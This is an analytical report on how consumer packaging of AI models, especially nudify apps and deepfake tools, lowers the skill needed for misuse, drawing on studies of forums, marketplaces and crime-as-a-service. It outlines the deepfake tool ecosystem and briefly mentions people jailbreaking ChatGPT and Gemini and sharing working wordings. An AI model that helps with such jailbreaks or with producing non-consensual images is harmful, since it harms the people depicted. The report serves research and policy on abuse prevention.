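# How consumer packaging of AI tools lowers the skill needed for misuse

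## From research code to consumer product

Packaging turns an AI model, or the research code behind one, into a product that people can use without technical knowledge. A chatbot is a packaged language model, and a phone app that redraws photographs is a packaged image model. Most of this work serves ordinary customers, but some of it also helps people who want to hurt or defraud someone and could never have built the tool themselves. This has become a practical worry in four areas: sexual deepfakes, voice cloning, hacking and biology. In each, packaging lowers the skill threshold, the least knowledge and effort a person needs to get a given harmful result.

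A model on its own is of little use to most people. It is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training, and it needs other software to feed it requests and turn its output into words or pictures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses OpenAI's products to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software for processing content. Developers can also add protections when they build the system, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, so a packaged product is sometimes safer than the bare model inside it.

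Prices show roughly how much the surrounding system matters. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download its parameters and run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that this takes at least eight data-centre chips at about $25,000 each, not counting servers or the staff to set them up. Access to the same model through a hosting company cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $16 per million of output. A model can therefore be public for months but remain out of reach for nearly everyone until somebody hosts it.

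Smaller open-weight models narrow that gap, since some run on a home computer. They are also harder to control. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps it on servers, sees the requests and can cut a user off, but nobody can do that to a copy on a private machine.

### Six forms of one capability

The ability to make a realistic picture of a particular real person in a scene that never happened has passed through roughly six forms. Products often skip one, and the old forms stay in circulation.

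An AI image tool starts as a research paper. Most image models now in common use are diffusion models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that these models learn by adding noise to pictures and then reversing the process, guided by a text description. Someone who has only a paper describing such a model has no program to run. To use the idea, they must know enough machine learning to write the program, own or rent the chips for training, gather the images and work through many failures.

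A code repository, a public folder of program files that often includes the trained weights, saves the user from having to reinvent anything. The user still has to install the right supporting software, configure the model and make sense of error messages, on a computer with a good graphics card. The first face-swap programs were at this stage, and Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that they required considerable expertise and gave uneven results. A patient programmer with no background in AI could probably manage, but most people could not.

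Someone then builds a graphical interface for the code and writes a guide. Users no longer need to know how to program. They need only a powerful enough computer and the patience to follow instructions. If the guide doesn't solve a problem, they can usually ask for help on a forum. Ding and colleagues describe online communities, some with around 100,000 members, where newcomers learn from experienced users.

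A LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a small add-on file that adapts an image model to a particular person or style. A general image model can draw people, but it has no data on somebody's classmate, and retraining all of it to add one face takes a lot of computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If one layer of the model is a grid *W* of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, it holds a million values. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* might be 1,000 by 8 and *A* 8 by 1,000. Training then has to set only 16,000 values, under 2% of the layer. Hawkins and colleagues report that people can make such a file from as few as 20 images in about 15 minutes, using 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a powerful home computer can have. This is packaging on a very small scale, because one skilled person trains the file and anyone who already has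 the base model can download and use it.

A hosted website removes the hardware requirement for the user. The operator runs the model, and the user needs only a browser, a photograph and perhaps a means of payment. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that people with hosted access can generally do only what the operator has provided for. This limit does not hinder users of a single-purpose site. A nudify app (an app, website or bot that makes AI-generated nude or sexual images of real people without their consent) can work without written instructions, because the photograph is the only input it needs.

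A phone app or a bot inside a messaging service changes less than the website did, but it removes some of the remaining friction. The app store handles search, installation and often payment. With a bot, the user sends a photograph just as they would send one to a friend. The user still has to know that the tool exists and what to search for.

When a large platform offers the capability as a button or command, even the remaining effort disappears, because the user already has an account and the victim's photograph is already on the screen. In late December 2025, X users could type a short request to the Grok chatbot under someone's picture, and the altered image appeared in the replies, so the same request both created and published it.

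None of these steps requires a better model. Ding and Suresh (2025) observe in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that many nudify services rest on older face-swapping code whose output often looks fake, and that the people in the pictures are still harmed. Some increases in misuse could therefore come from making older AI easier to use rather than from improvements in the AI itself.

Developers have since built agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that they can carry out a task step by step on their own. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* how programming agents work. Developers train the model to produce commands such as "read this file" or "write this file" along with its ordinary text. A surrounding program picks out the commands, runs them, adds the relevant files to the next request and repeats the process. Someone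 who gets a program from a chatbot still has to run it and diagnose any errors. An agent does much of that too, so packaging here reduces the skill needed to apply an answer as well as the skill needed to get one.

### The services behind a packaged tool

Someone who has downloaded an image model can run it at home without anyone's permission. A website's users depend on its operator, who in turn needs a hosting company, a domain name, a stream of customers and a way to collect their money. Packaging therefore shifts the skilled work from the user to a chain of businesses, any of which might refuse to take part. A service is a chokepoint if a packaged tool depends on it and its refusal can stop or hinder the tool.

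Ding and colleagues produced the most complete map of the chain behind synthetic intimate images. They drew on over a hundred sources, including academic studies, investigative journalism, company policies and laws, and focused on technologies that several sources documented. They grouped these technologies into eleven categories across five roles.

| Role | Categories | What the packaged tool or its users get |
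|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; generative AI interfaces | The pictures a model learns from, the model, and the app, site or chatbot in front of it |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | Places to post the results, from social media to dedicated sites |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertisement platforms; app stores | New users, and help for those who get stuck |
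| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms; critical service providers | Storage for code and models; cloud computing, domain names and sign-in |
| Monetization | Payment processors | Income |

Each category is a function, and one company may perform several. The map's examples include Google as a search engine, an app store, a sign-in service and a payment service. In the Grok case, a single corporate group supplied the model, the interface and the channel where the images appeared, so fewer outsiders could refuse to take part.

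Ding and colleagues point out a gap in the map. They knew of no study of the link between generative models and nudify apps, whose operators say they use generative AI but do not specify which model. This link is where research code becomes a consumer product. The map also shows who takes part, but it does not estimate how much misuse would fall if, say, the payment companies withdrew. A service that appears in every case may still be easy to replace. The map also does not apply unchanged to other kinds of harm. A fraudster with a cloned voice needs a telephone line more than an image site, and someone who wants to misuse biology needs a laboratory, which no app supplies.

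### Crime tools for people who could not build them

Computer crime went through the same change decades before generative AI. According to Hughes and colleagues, in the 1980s it was the work of a tiny population of fairly skilled people who wrote their own tools. During the 1990s a crowd of apprentices formed around them, known in the scene as "skids", who ran other people's programs with little idea of how they worked.

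*Early Phishing* (Rekouche, 2011) describes one such program, AOHell, which Rekouche wrote as a teenager. In 1994, only a few people on the online service AOL were tricking subscribers out of their passwords, and they did it by hand. AOHell automated the trick from January 1995. Rekouche assumed that users knew nothing and gave the program simple controls and a prominent Help button. People used it in thousands of attacks that year, and by September there were dozens of imitations. Many of the teenagers who used it first got it for its other features, such as a way to knock friends offline.

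Rekouche's account illustrates the role of packaging but does not isolate its effect. Rekouche wrote the software and may not be impartial about its importance. The account also attributes the growth in misuse to AOL's rising membership and weak billing checks. In addition, the software both let novices take part and let each of them contact 200 or 300 people in the few minutes before AOL closed the account. Nobody can now say how much of the growth came from ease of use and how much from speed.

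Ready-made kits spread to other crimes. In February 2001, a 20-year-old Dutchman downloaded a worm-making toolkit and had a working email worm within hours. It spread worldwide the next day.

Hughes and colleagues describe the commercial reasons for the shift from selling tools to renting services. The early tools were hard to use, so helping buyers became a separate trade. Sellers later found it more profitable to bundle the tool with the help and charge for the result, a model called cybercrime-as-a-service. For example, criminals could lease the Blackhole exploit kit, which broke into the computers of people visiting web pages, for a set period or a set number of infections. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats an estimate that the kit accounted for more than half of web threats in 2012. Its operator's arrest in 2013 shut it down.

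The most thoroughly packaged example is the "booter", a website that rents out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the price at a few dollars a month, or around $20 for unlimited use. Customers need hardly any skill, and some are teenagers who want to disrupt an online school exam or throw an opponent out of a game.

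Booters, like nudify apps, depend on other businesses. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) traced their reliance on advertising, hosting and payment services and argued that cutting off convenient payment could shrink them. PayPal closed booter accounts in 2017. Vu and colleagues report that revenue fell sharply and the operators moved to cryptocurrency. Police later seized 49 booter domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. Over half of the first group came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. The first round of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the effect on the total lasted about six weeks at most, and the second round had almost no effect. Part of the problem with such campaigns is displacement, in which misuse moves to another tool or site after one is blocked.

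*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) reports that people who work in trust and safety, the field of keeping abuse off online services, expect generative AI to bring in new attackers, just as scam toolkits did. This is an informed expectation, not a measurement. The precedent also suggests that AI may add less to some attacks, because an unskilled person in 2015 could already rent the means to knock a website offline for a few dollars. AI's uplift, meaning the gain in what people achieve with it over what they achieve without it, has to be measured against what such services already made possible. Packaging has more room to make a difference where no cheap service existed before.

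### Built for abuse, loosely guarded, or well guarded

The makers of packaged tools have different intentions, which affects what anyone can usefully ask of them. Ding and Suresh counted nearly 200 nudify programs built on open code, and they argue that policy is too often based on the idea of a trustworthy technology misused by a bad user. These programs are designed to produce harmful output. Standard safeguards don't work on them, because a filter for forbidden words is useless when the user types no words, and the operator doesn't want one anyway. Pressure has to come from the services these programs rely on or from the law.

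A general-purpose tool with weak safeguards is a different case, because it has legitimate customers and an owner with something to lose. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harm that requires specialist adaptation of a model from harm that a public product permits "out of the box", and give Grok's image generator as an example of the second. Its owner could tighten the generator's safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has much less control, because people who run the model on their own machines can choose not to use any filter it may ship with.

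People also misuse products from careful developers. Some get around the safeguards by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model produces what it should refuse. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by *WIRED* that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. The trust-and-safety workers said from experience that jailbreaking mainstream models often takes little technical skill. If so, that may be partly because few users have to devise a jailbreak themselves. One person finds a wording that works and posts it for others to copy, as with a LoRA file or an AOL password kit. A novice in a group chat can then get past a safeguard that would have stopped them if they were working alone.

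These labels apply to products, not to the models inside them. The same open-weight image model can run both an illustrator's software and a nudify app, and the model's developer may not know the app exists.

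## Which barriers packaging removes, and how that changes the amount of misuse

### Eight barriers

Someone who starts from an open-weight model to make synthetic intimate images, the kind that nudify apps produce, faces eight barriers, roughly in the order below. A hosted site or app removes most of them.

| Barrier | Running the model at home | Using a hosted site or app |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the tool | Learn which model, program and add-on files work together | Learn that the product exists and what to search for |
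| Hardware | Own or rent a good graphics card | A phone is enough |
| Installation | Set up several pieces of software that have to match | None, or one tap |
| Training data | Gather about 20 pictures of the person for a LoRA | Usually one photograph |
| Tuning | Adjust settings and wording over many attempts | The operator has done it already |
| Troubleshooting | Read error messages, search, ask on a forum | Try again, or switch to another site |
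| Payment | Nothing per image once the hardware is there | A few free images, then a charge |
| Fear of being caught | No outsider sees the work | The operator receives the photograph and perhaps payment details |

Packaging can add payment as a barrier, though a low one. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that nudify sites typically give away one to five images and then charge between $0.10 and $0.50 per image. A curious person can therefore try the tool before deciding whether to pay.

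It is harder to judge whether packaging reduces the fear of being caught. Someone who uses a website leaves more of a trail than someone who works on their own computer, so packaging may raise the actual risk of being caught. But people act on the risk they perceive. ISD reports that many sites show the logos of well-known payment companies, which makes them look like ordinary shops. Bots inside the messaging service Telegram often take its in-app currency, so the user doesn't have to give the bot a card number.

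Finding the tool remains a barrier, however simple the tool is to use. A quarter of visits to the ten most visited nudify sites came from unpaid search results, and about half came from people who went straight to the site.

In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) tested how much people struggle to find a tool and get it to work. They asked 39 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to make a video in which a member of the research team appeared to speak a sentence they supplied. They gave participants all the footage they needed and two hours to make the video with any tool they liked. Nine participants (23.1%) succeeded in faking both the picture and the voice. Half of the requests for help concerned debugging, and 40% of the participants said they had lost motivation.

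Mehta and colleagues then invited the same people back, told them which tools to use and gave them tutorials. This time 17 of 29 (58.6%) succeeded. Even if the ten people who didn't return had all failed, the rate would have been 17 of 39 (44%), so dropouts alone can't explain the improvement. Practice might explain some of it, because everyone had already spent two hours on the same task.

The participants were also more capable than most of the public. Eleven of the original 39 had taken a machine-learning course, and the research team gave directions to anyone who was stuck for more than ten minutes. Even so, five reviewers judged every finished video to be fake, although the pictures from the second session looked realistic with the sound off. Even when participants had the right tools and a tutorial, most of their remaining requests for help were about debugging. A finished app would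 have removed that barrier too, but the study did not include one.

### Attempts, success and output

A simple model helps to show when removing a barrier makes a large difference:

misuse = people who attempt it × chance of success × output per person

People attempt misuse when it takes less effort than they will tolerate. Effort here means hours of work, but money spent or fear can count as extra hours. The next two examples use invented numbers.

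Suppose one million people are inclined to make a certain kind of fake image. The most time each would spend on it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours, so most would give up before 10 hours and a few would continue for far longer. The share willing to spend *t* hours is e^(−*t*/10). If the job takes 40 hours, e^(−4), or 1.8%, would do it, which is about 18,000 people. If an app cuts the job to six minutes, or 0.1 hours, e^(−0.01), or 99%, would do it, which is about 990,000 people. The app would increase the number of attempts 54-fold without changing anyone's intentions.

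Most of that growth would come before the app was polished. Cutting the job from 40 hours to one would bring the number to about 905,000, and the final cut to six minutes would add only 85,000. But this depends heavily on the mean time people will tolerate, which is a guess. If the mean were 15 minutes, about 18,000 people would attempt a one-hour job and about 670,000 a six-minute one, so most of the growth would come from the final cut. It is therefore hard to predict whether a guide, a website or a phone app will produce the biggest increase.

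As a second illustration, suppose 10,000 people attempt a task with many steps. An AI tool raises the chance of success at one step from 5% to 95%, but the chance of getting through all the remaining steps stays at one in 1,000. The expected number of completions rises from 0.5 (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.001) to 9.5 (10,000 × 0.95 × 0.001). An experiment on that one step would correctly show a 19-fold improvement. Yet the tool adds nine expected completions, and even a perfect tool for that step could not raise the expected total above 10.

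The results differ because the tools leave different barriers in place. In the image example, effort was the only barrier, a great many people were already inclined to try, and the app removed nearly all of the effort. In the example with many steps, a barrier that the tool does not affect still stops 999 people in every 1,000. If the remaining steps succeeded half the time instead, the same tool would raise completions from 250 to 4,750.

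Nudify apps resemble the image example because the picture is the finished product. Advice about biology may be closer to the other example if practical laboratory skill is still scarce. The model's total doesn't measure severity, so nine extra completions could still be a disaster if each one did enough harm.

The model also oversimplifies by treating its three factors as separate. People who attempt a task only because it has become easy are probably less determined than those who were willing to spend 40 hours on it. If hard steps remain, these newcomers may give up at them, and the average chance of success would fall as attempts increased.

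Packaging can increase the amount of misuse without adding new offenders, because it can let existing offenders produce more. Someone who already knew how to make fake images by hand may make hundreds once a website automates the work. A rise in the number of images is therefore weak evidence that novices have started making them, unless the data also include the number of people who made them.

### Learning the skill on a forum

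People who don't use an app can ask somebody else for the image or learn to make it themselves. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied both in *It Takes a Forum*. They collected 282,154 comments from a recurring thread on 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content. The material dates from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They analysed the text and did not look at the images.

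Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, recording what each comment did and its author's role. Software trained on these labels then classified the rest. Its F1 score, which falls with both wrong and missed labels and is 1 when there are none, was 0.85 for the author's role and 0.68 for what the comment did. Reddit's longer and more varied posts did not suit this method, so the researchers searched them for the names of commercial nudify apps instead.

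Asking somebody else rarely worked. Of 17,702 requests for images on 4chan, only 62 (0.4%) received a reply containing an image or another resource. Of all 26,523 requests, including those for software and guides, 983 (3.7%) received such a reply. Both rates are approximate because the software missed some labels and people may have answered in private groups that the researchers could not see.

Some of the people who made these unanswered requests probably lacked only the skill. But nudify sites were already drawing millions of visits a month in 2025, so many requesters could have used one. The 4chan users seem to have had a low opinion of such products, since 30% of reactions to links to them were negative, while about 90% of reactions to shared LoRA files were positive. An unmet request may therefore come from someone who wants a better or more specific picture than an app would give,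 or who hopes a stranger will do the work for free.

Learning was a more promising route. Whoever started a new thread posted links to the same set of guides, so newcomers could find them easily. The guides explained how to train a LoRA, including on rented computers, and linked to 156 finished LoRA files depicting 141 famous women. The people who shared such material and answered questions, whom Medeiros and colleagues call "educators", wrote only 1.3% of the comments. One user asked for help preparing training pictures, received a tutorial and later posted a first image. Another, who wanted to make pictures of people they knew, was told to follow the usual guide with different photographs.

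To see whether teaching led people to make images, Medeiros and colleagues followed the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 posted AI-made images at some point. Seventy-one of the 172 had first appeared in another role, usually just joining in the conversation. Forty of the 71 (56.3%) had interacted with an educator before posting their first image.

This association doesn't prove that the teaching caused the change. The study does not report the most important comparison, which is how many of the 219 named users who posted no images had also dealt with an educator. If about 56% of them had too, contact with educators would not distinguish creators from non-creators. Even if the share was much lower, someone who has already decided to make images is more likely to look for a teacher. People who post a lot also have more chances both to meet an educator and to share an image.

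The data also have problems. More than 95% of the comments were anonymous, and the few people who chose a name may not resemble the rest. A user's first image under that name may not be their first overall. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that 56.3% may be too low because some users were already creators when the data began. It could just as well be too high, because nobody knows how many of those earlier creators had a teacher. The safest reading is that teaching was available, many new creators had some contact with it, and learning this way took more initiative than uploading a photograph.

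Reddit users had less to learn. Of the 17,386 users, 1,543 mentioned a commercial nudify app, and two-thirds of those also posted a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits when others follow it or buy something. One post about a nudify bot attracted more than 380 replies with such links. The main remaining barrier to using these products was finding them, and the credits gave existing customers a reason to help others do that.

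### From a low barrier to a large business

A tool can be easy to use and still never spread. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) draws on case studies of cybercrime to offer a way to think about why. It treats criminals as entrepreneurs and traces each new kind of crime, through six questions, from first experiments to its eventual limit. The examples below apply this account to nudify apps.

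1. What has to exist before the crime can start? Here, open-weight image models and the photographs that people post of themselves and their friends.
2. What are the barriers to entry? The operator needs enough skill to turn a model into a working service.
3. How can it scale up? Search results, advertisements and referral credits bring in customers.
4. What holds growth back? Collecting money is one bottleneck, since payment companies may refuse the business.
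5. Why do defenders fail to stop it? They may be absent, slow or in another country.
6. Where does growth end? Operators may run out of people who want the product, or compete for the same customers until there is little profit left.

This account concerns the people who run a criminal business, not their customers. Packaging moves the skilled work to these operators, so perhaps a few dozen people need the skill instead of a million. The amount of misuse then depends on whether those few can find customers and get paid.

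On the computer-security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Hughes and colleagues, who created the framework, compare criminal operators to people running a start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall", because they have no outside investors and must pay for new products out of their profits. Hughes and colleagues add that nobody protects a new criminal venture from predatory rivals and that useful knowledge spreads poorly among criminals. Many experiments fail before they grow, and those that succeed take a long time to do so. A new packaged tool may therefore have little effect for months or years, and its early numbers are a poor guide to its eventual size.

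The last of the six questions already applies to the first illustration, which assumes a million people inclined to misuse. Once 990,000 of them are using the app, making it even easier to use can add at most 10,000 more. Any growth in misuse beyond that has to come from more output per person or from new people becoming inclined to misuse.

The framework fits the 4chan thread less well. People there gave away files and advice, so a payment company's refusal would hardly affect them. The framework also helps an investigator see only where a kind of misuse might stall, not estimate how much misuse there will be if it doesn't.

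### Packaging, better models, price and publicity

When misuse rises after an app appears, ease of use is only one possible cause. The model behind the app may be better than earlier ones, which makes the results more tempting and misuse more likely to succeed. The price may be lower. News coverage makes more people aware of the app and may interest some who had never considered misusing AI. These changes also influence one another, since a good new model attracts app developers and a popular app gets into the news.

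Publicity can raise interest in a tool even when the tool becomes harder to get. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) describes how the creator of DeepNude, an early nudify app released in June 2019, withdrew it the day after an article about it appeared. Mentions of the app on a 4chan board for requesting sexual images still peaked at 4,705 in the week after the article. In August 2021, a British member of parliament called for a ban on another nudify app, and Google searches for that app and similar products jumped. Mentions and searches don't measure how many images people made, so misuse may have risen much less than interest. But a researcher who saw only the 2019 jump might easily have attributed all of it to how simple the app was to use.

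Visitor counts give an idea of scale but are a poor guide to growth. According to ISD, the research company Graphika found 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in 2023. Puglielli and Craanen counted almost 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025, and ISD's later survey found more than 40 million monthly visitors to 181 sites between December 2025 and March 2026. The last survey covered nearly six times as many sites as the one before, so some of the apparent doubling within a year must come from the wider search. The totals may also count a person once for each site they visit, and some visitors never make an image.

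Forum studies such as that of Medeiros and colleagues are better for finding out how people learn and what they find difficult. They miss people who gave up without posting, and people who used an app successfully and had no reason to visit a forum. Packaging is most likely to have brought in these successful app users.

A randomised experiment can deal with many of these problems. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use the same model either as research code or as a finished app, and any large difference in success between the groups would be due to packaging. Comparing people using a chatbot with people using ordinary web search would instead measure uplift from the whole product, without separating the effect of the model from that of the chat window. Neither experiment would show how many people outside the study would try, because the researchers recruit the participants and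 set them the task. In the image illustration, the number of people who try accounts for all of the growth.

To learn about attempts, researchers need a natural experiment, a real event that suddenly changes one condition, so that they can compare misuse before and after. If some comparable groups were unaffected, researchers can estimate what would have happened without the event by building a synthetic control, a weighted mix of those groups whose misuse followed the same trend as the affected group's before the event. This can remove the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as a general improvement in image models, but not the effect of publicity that arrives with the event and concerns only the affected group.

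In the Grok case, it is hard to separate the effect of ease of use from the effect of publicity. ISD found that requests to the chatbot to change the appearance of women in pictures were concentrated between late December 2025 and 11 January 2026, when media attention was also at its peak. The requests caused some of the coverage, which may in turn have led to more requests. A cleaner test would be a change in ease of use that hardly anyone reports on, such as an app adding a sign-up step for users in one country. But the operator may be the only one who knows about such a change, and the operator of a nudify app has little reason to share the data.

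## Apps that make sexual deepfakes

Nudify apps are the latest in a line of tools that began with free face-swap code in 2017. Since then, the number of photographs of the target that a user needs has fallen from thousands to one, and the price of a finished picture has dropped to as little as six cents. The apps' share of the growth in abuse is harder to determine.

### From thousands of photographs to one

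The 2017 programs put one person's face on another person's body in an existing video. Reddit banned its main forum for such videos in 2018, and the community regrouped on MrDeepFakes, a site that combined a video library, a help forum and a marketplace until it closed in May 2025. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, collected the site's public records in late 2023, when it held almost 43,000 videos.

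The older method took a lot of work. Moderators on the forum told beginners to gather 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face, covering many angles and expressions. The user then had to clean and align the pictures, learn a complicated program and run it on a powerful graphics card. Half of the forum's threads about making videos were about troubleshooting.

Members saved one another some of this work by sharing finished collections of face pictures, nearly always for free. This mostly helped people who wanted videos of celebrities. Han and colleagues counted 326 requests for a new collection, and only 8% produced a download link. Anyone who wanted a video of a neighbour would have had to find thousands of pictures of that person.

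People could skip all of this by paying a creator. Sellers who named a price asked for $87.50 per video on average, and moderators warned buyers that offers below $50 meant poor work. Buyers needed no technical skill but still had to negotiate with a stranger and wait for the video.

DeepNude, a desktop program released in June 2019, needed only one photograph, so users no longer had to find a video or build a collection of faces. It did not work on pictures of men because its developer had trained it on pictures of women.

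Open-weight image models made more realistic pictures and let users describe any scene, but they were in some ways harder for novices to use. Users had to install software again, and they needed a LoRA to draw a private person. For famous targets, sharing LoRAs solved that problem, as sharing had on MrDeepFakes. ISD cites a count of nearly 35,000 downloadable model files published since late 2022 that reproduce a real person's likeness.

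Users of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, could also post bounties, which are rewards for making what they request. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports 321 bounties for deepfakes of real people, 289 targeting women and 31 targeting men. Only 24 were for sexual material, but that may understate the sexual use, because a LoRA (a small add-on to an image model) trained on someone's face can put that face in any scene.

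Websites, Telegram bots and phone apps then adopted the newer models and, like DeepNude, needed only a single photograph. ISD found at least 36 such bots in March 2026. Some bot operators post a link to a backup in case Telegram removes the bot, so customers don't have to search for a replacement.

People can still hire someone to make AI sexual content. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 listings for it on the freelance marketplace Fiverr, and 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some sellers train LoRA files to order, so a customer can now commission a reusable tool instead of a single video. The listings are not all evidence of abuse, because over half of the sellers cater to people who publish on the subscription site OnlyFans, some of whom may want pictures of themselves or of invented characters.

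### A thin layer over an existing model

Many nudify businesses may have built little more than the interface. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 sites in July 2024 and found that many operators said they had built on open-source models. The researchers went through each site as a new customer would, recording its features and prices. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs of people, so their results describe what the sites advertised, which may be better than what the sites delivered.

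On one of the 20 sites, a human "expert" still did the work, using AI tools to undress the person in the photograph for $20 an image. The other 19 sites were automatic, and their cheapest paid plans averaged 31 cents an image, ranging from 6 cents to $1. There was only one human seller for comparison, but the product was much the same, so this is a reasonable guide to how much automation saves. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the $87.50 video from MrDeepFakes with an average of 64 cents on the nudify sites. That exaggerates the fall in price, because a video takes more work than a picture. The paper also doesn't explain why its average is about twice the one in the audit.

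Fourteen of the 20 sites offered something free to attract customers. Eight of those provided a free nude image but blurred it or put a large watermark over it, so users could see that the tool worked but had to pay for a clean copy. Free offers were even more common in a later sample of 29 apps studied by Kaylee Williams, a doctoral student at Columbia Journalism School, where 26 had a free trial or a free tier (Bernard, 2025, *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*).

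Heavy users pay less per image on the paid plans. Seven of the sites in the 2024 audit gave subscribers on bigger plans a larger discount on extra credits, and ISD found an unlimited plan for $199.99 a year.

Customers also do much of the advertising. Five of the 20 sites gave any user two or three credits for each new person they brought in. Eight paid selected promoters a share of the revenue, between 25% and 50% where disclosed. About two-thirds of the apps in Williams's sample rewarded recruitment in some way. According to ISD, one operator claims to have paid over $2.6 million in commission at rates of up to 40%. If so, customers who came through promoters spent at least $6.5 million, but the operator has a reason to exaggerate if it wants to attract promoters.

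Some operators sell other people the means to start their own nudify sites. Five of the 20 sites sold access to their model through an API, which lets another website send in photographs and get pictures back. Prices ranged from $20 to $299, and the most expensive option included a manager and a marketing plan. The buyer adds a name and a design and can open a site without knowing how to run an image model.

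The number of sites is a poor measure of the number of independent businesses. ISD found at least 12 groups of sites with the same browser icon, which suggests common ownership, although resold copies of one product might also share an icon. One operator ran two sites and three promotional accounts on X, each aimed at customers of a different gender or sexual orientation.

### What 40 million visitors means

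ISD compiled its list of 181 sites by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo, following links from the sites it found and collecting links from social media posts. Analysts then checked by hand that each site could produce sexualised images. Together, the sites drew about 40 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, according to estimates from SimilarWeb, a company that models website traffic. The most popular site accounted for more than 9 million. SimilarWeb had no data for 21 of the sites, and the search would have missed any site that was hard to find.

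Many of these visitors come back, which is a better sign of real use than a single visit. The ten biggest sites had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month, which is more than the monthly number of unique visitors to all the sites combined.

These traffic figures don't measure the amount of abuse. ISD included general image editors, face-swap sites and clothes-changing tools if they lacked safeguards against sexual use, and some of their visitors presumably had harmless purposes. Others look around and leave, or upload a picture of themselves. But one visitor may make hundreds of images, and the total leaves out Telegram bots, phone apps and models run at home.

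The traffic figure is a poor guide to how many abusive images the sites produce. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 2% of 40 million visitors made one abusive image each, the sites would produce 800,000 a month, but if 20% made five each, they would produce 40 million. Both totals are compatible with ISD's data, and ISD states that it did not try to quantify the scale of the problem.

Download totals for phone apps have similar weaknesses. People install apps they never open, and most users of an app that can undress someone in a photograph may have installed it for something else.

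### From celebrities to private people

MrDeepFakes officially allowed only videos of celebrities, defined as people with more than 100,000 followers on most social media platforms or 200,000 on TikTok. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 (14%) fell far below the threshold, including 29 for whom they found no online presence. Two users had posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had few or no followers. In the marketplace, one buyer asked for a video of someone described as the buyer's partner, sent only a few photos, and reported receiving the video within a week.

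Private people are the targets of most requests and most AI-made sexual content on a 4chan board where users post a photograph and ask others to make a sexual picture of the person in it. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 3,661 threads from this board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Their software identified 15,902 sexual AI images. They also counted all 8,203 videos, because over 98% of a random sample of 200 was AI-made sexual content. Private people were the targets in 55.8% of the 24,105 files, with a higher share among videos (60.3%) than among images (53.5%). They were also the targets of 12,615 of the 16,876 requests, or about three-quarters.

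A language model classified people as celebrities or private people, counting influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities. It was right about 88% of the time on 100 test images. At that error rate, if all its mistakes went in the same direction, the true share of files showing private people could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. Private people would be very common targets on this board at either figure, but they might not be the majority.

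Cui and colleagues present their result as a rise from 4.7% in earlier research, but that baseline seems to be a mistake. Han and colleagues reported that 95.3% of the people they looked up were women, so 4.7% is the share who were not women and does not measure fame. The closest figure in their study is the 14% who fell far below the site's threshold. That is also a poor baseline, because MrDeepFakes banned private targets and Han and colleagues looked up only the people who appeared most often. The 4chan board has no such ban, and some of its creators refuse requests for celebrities. The two studies therefore cannot show how quickly targeting changed.

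There is still good reason to think it did change. When a fake required thousands of photographs, most private people were protected because too few pictures of them existed. A tool that needs only one photograph removes that protection. The 4chan data fit this explanation. SDXL, a version of the image model Stable Diffusion for which users have shared many celebrity LoRAs, produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the images of private people. The choice of model differed much less between the two groups for videos, which users can make by animating a single photograph.

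### Teenagers, schools and hotlines

A nudify app can make a sexual deepfake from one photograph on a classmate's social media profile, and the operators do little to keep teenagers out. Of the 163 sites on ISD's list that people in the United Kingdom could open, only two verified that the user was an adult, 61 asked the user to click "yes", and 100 had no age check or disclaimer. In the 2024 audit, six of the 20 sites never asked about the user's age. Only seven required the person in the photograph to be an adult, and they stated this only in their terms of service.

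Some of the promotion seems likely to reach teenagers. ISD found a TikTok post inviting viewers to upload a photo of their crush, and advertising for a nudify tool under pictures of a visibly underage girl. School staff are potential targets too. One forum user asked others for images of a teacher to damage her employment.

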